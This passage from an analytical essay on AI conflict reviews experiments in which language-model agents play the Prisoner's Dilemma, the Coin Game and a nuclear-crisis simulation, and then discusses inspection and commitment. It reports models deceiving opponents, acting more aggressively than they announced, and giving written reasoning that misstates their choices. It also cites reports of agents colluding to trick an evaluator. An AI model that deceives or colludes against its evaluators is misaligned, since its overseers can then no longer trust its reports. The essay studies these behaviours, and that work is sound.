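Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents run by the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage an agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The agents played either a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

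The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers used the average scores to simulate evolution, the purely score-maximizing agents took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage. After that they relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma many settled on variants of tit for tat. Some of the cooperation therefore came from repetition, which two AI systems might not have if their first war destroyed one of them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by trial and error failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

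Lin and colleagues report that their code-writing agents solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. The agents' goals mostly matched in these tasks, so they had little reason to deceive each other.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and chose what they would really do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

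The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After one side made a nuclear threat or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models' announcements were also unreliable. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

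In Fearon's theory, a losing side should concede if fighting on would be worse. The models' refusal to concede doesn't prove they were irrational, because every game ended with a winner and a loser. A concession may have looked like a step toward defeat instead of a way to share the gains from peace.

GPT-5.2's behavior seems harder to reconcile with stable preferences. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, its median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. But a rational agent might also attack when it knows the game is about to end, because it has less to lose, and Chupilkin's agents always went to war when they knew the game had ten periods. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of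 the change.

The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to their decisions. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated sharply in the same turn. In another, Claude wrote that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but predicted only a demonstration. Just after that, GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike. An opponent that had read this reasoning could easily have expected more caution than the models showed.

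The theory also treats each side as a single actor, but with a language model it is unclear what that actor is, because the same weights can behave differently under different instructions. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness may have come from the role. Several agents may also act as one. Duclaux and colleagues cite August 2026 reports by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR about AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, which makes little sense if each agent is a separate player with its own interests. To predict such a system, B would have to understand the group as well as its members.

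### When partial progress backfires

In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges at low transparency. They don't claim that this holds in general. In a dispute that could lead to war, a small increase in transparency can make matters worse.

In the earlier treaty example, B should trust A if the chance that A will break the treaty is below about 26 percent, and attack otherwise. Suppose B can inspect A and predict with 88 percent accuracy whether A will break the treaty. The table shows how inspection changes the chance of a preventive war.

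| Chance that A would break the treaty | Chance of war without inspection | With 88 percent accuracy | With perfect inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the first row, B would have trusted A without inspection. With imperfect inspection, B attacks whenever the result is bad, and about a third of these attacks are on an A that would have kept the treaty. In the last row, even a good result leaves a 35 percent chance that A will break the treaty, so B attacks anyway. Inspection of this quality prevents war only in the middle row, where B would attack without inspection but trusts A after a good result.

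More credible commitments can cause a similar problem if, as Clifton warns, they encourage agents to make more threats. Suppose A gains 10 if B gives in to a threat and loses 10 if it has to carry the threat out. A will make the threat only if B is more than 50 percent likely to believe it and give in. If the likelihood is 40 percent, A makes no threats. At 60 percent, A always makes the threat and has to carry it out 40 percent of the time. At 95 percent, A still makes the threat but has to carry it out only 5 percent of the time. The danger is greatest when commitments are believable enough to make threats worthwhile but still often fail to convince. Clifton's evidence for the general claim is unpublished modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

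Payne thinks his simulation shows a "credibility trap", in which agents that believe each other's threats escalate faster. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. But this was a single game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert. Two copies of Gemini, which trusted each other much less, reached the nuclear level in the first turn. These games give little reason to think that credibility caused the escalation.

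Better prediction can hurt both sides even when nobody makes a threat. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, two partners can start a business that is worth 100 to each. One of them then protects her share with a four-letter password. Her partner won't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. But if he can easily simulate her, he can learn the password and take her money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither gets the 100. The password is like the weak point that kept a strong A from admitting inspectors.

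Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off if it uses few enough resources and the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments come close to this case, since the players have no secrets to protect and no dispute over how to share the gains. Partial transparency is therefore more promising for verifying that a rival is keeping a treaty than for negotiating the terms.

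### War before inspection

Clifton worries that AI systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can build a trustworthy successor. They may also be able to start one before they can inspect a rival's inner workings. Until they can do so, they may be little better than people at solving information and commitment problems.

There are reasons to expect AI systems to be able to start wars before they can fully inspect each other. A government can give an AI system control of weapons whenever it chooses, but mutual inspection requires both sides to agree. It also requires advances in understanding neural networks and in verifying what the hardware is running. Experiments with language models fit this pattern. The models in Payne's simulation could already plan deception and nuclear strikes, while the programs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's models learned to read were far simpler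 than the models themselves.

Inspection will probably also improve gradually, so systems could spend some time at the stage where it is accurate enough to provoke attacks and make threats worthwhile, but not accurate enough for the two sides to rely on.

Agreements made during this period might have to depend on what people can already inspect. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data center's electricity use without understanding the networks running there. These checks would not reveal what A wants, but a limit on A's computing capacity could slow the growth of its power while researchers worked on better ways to read it.
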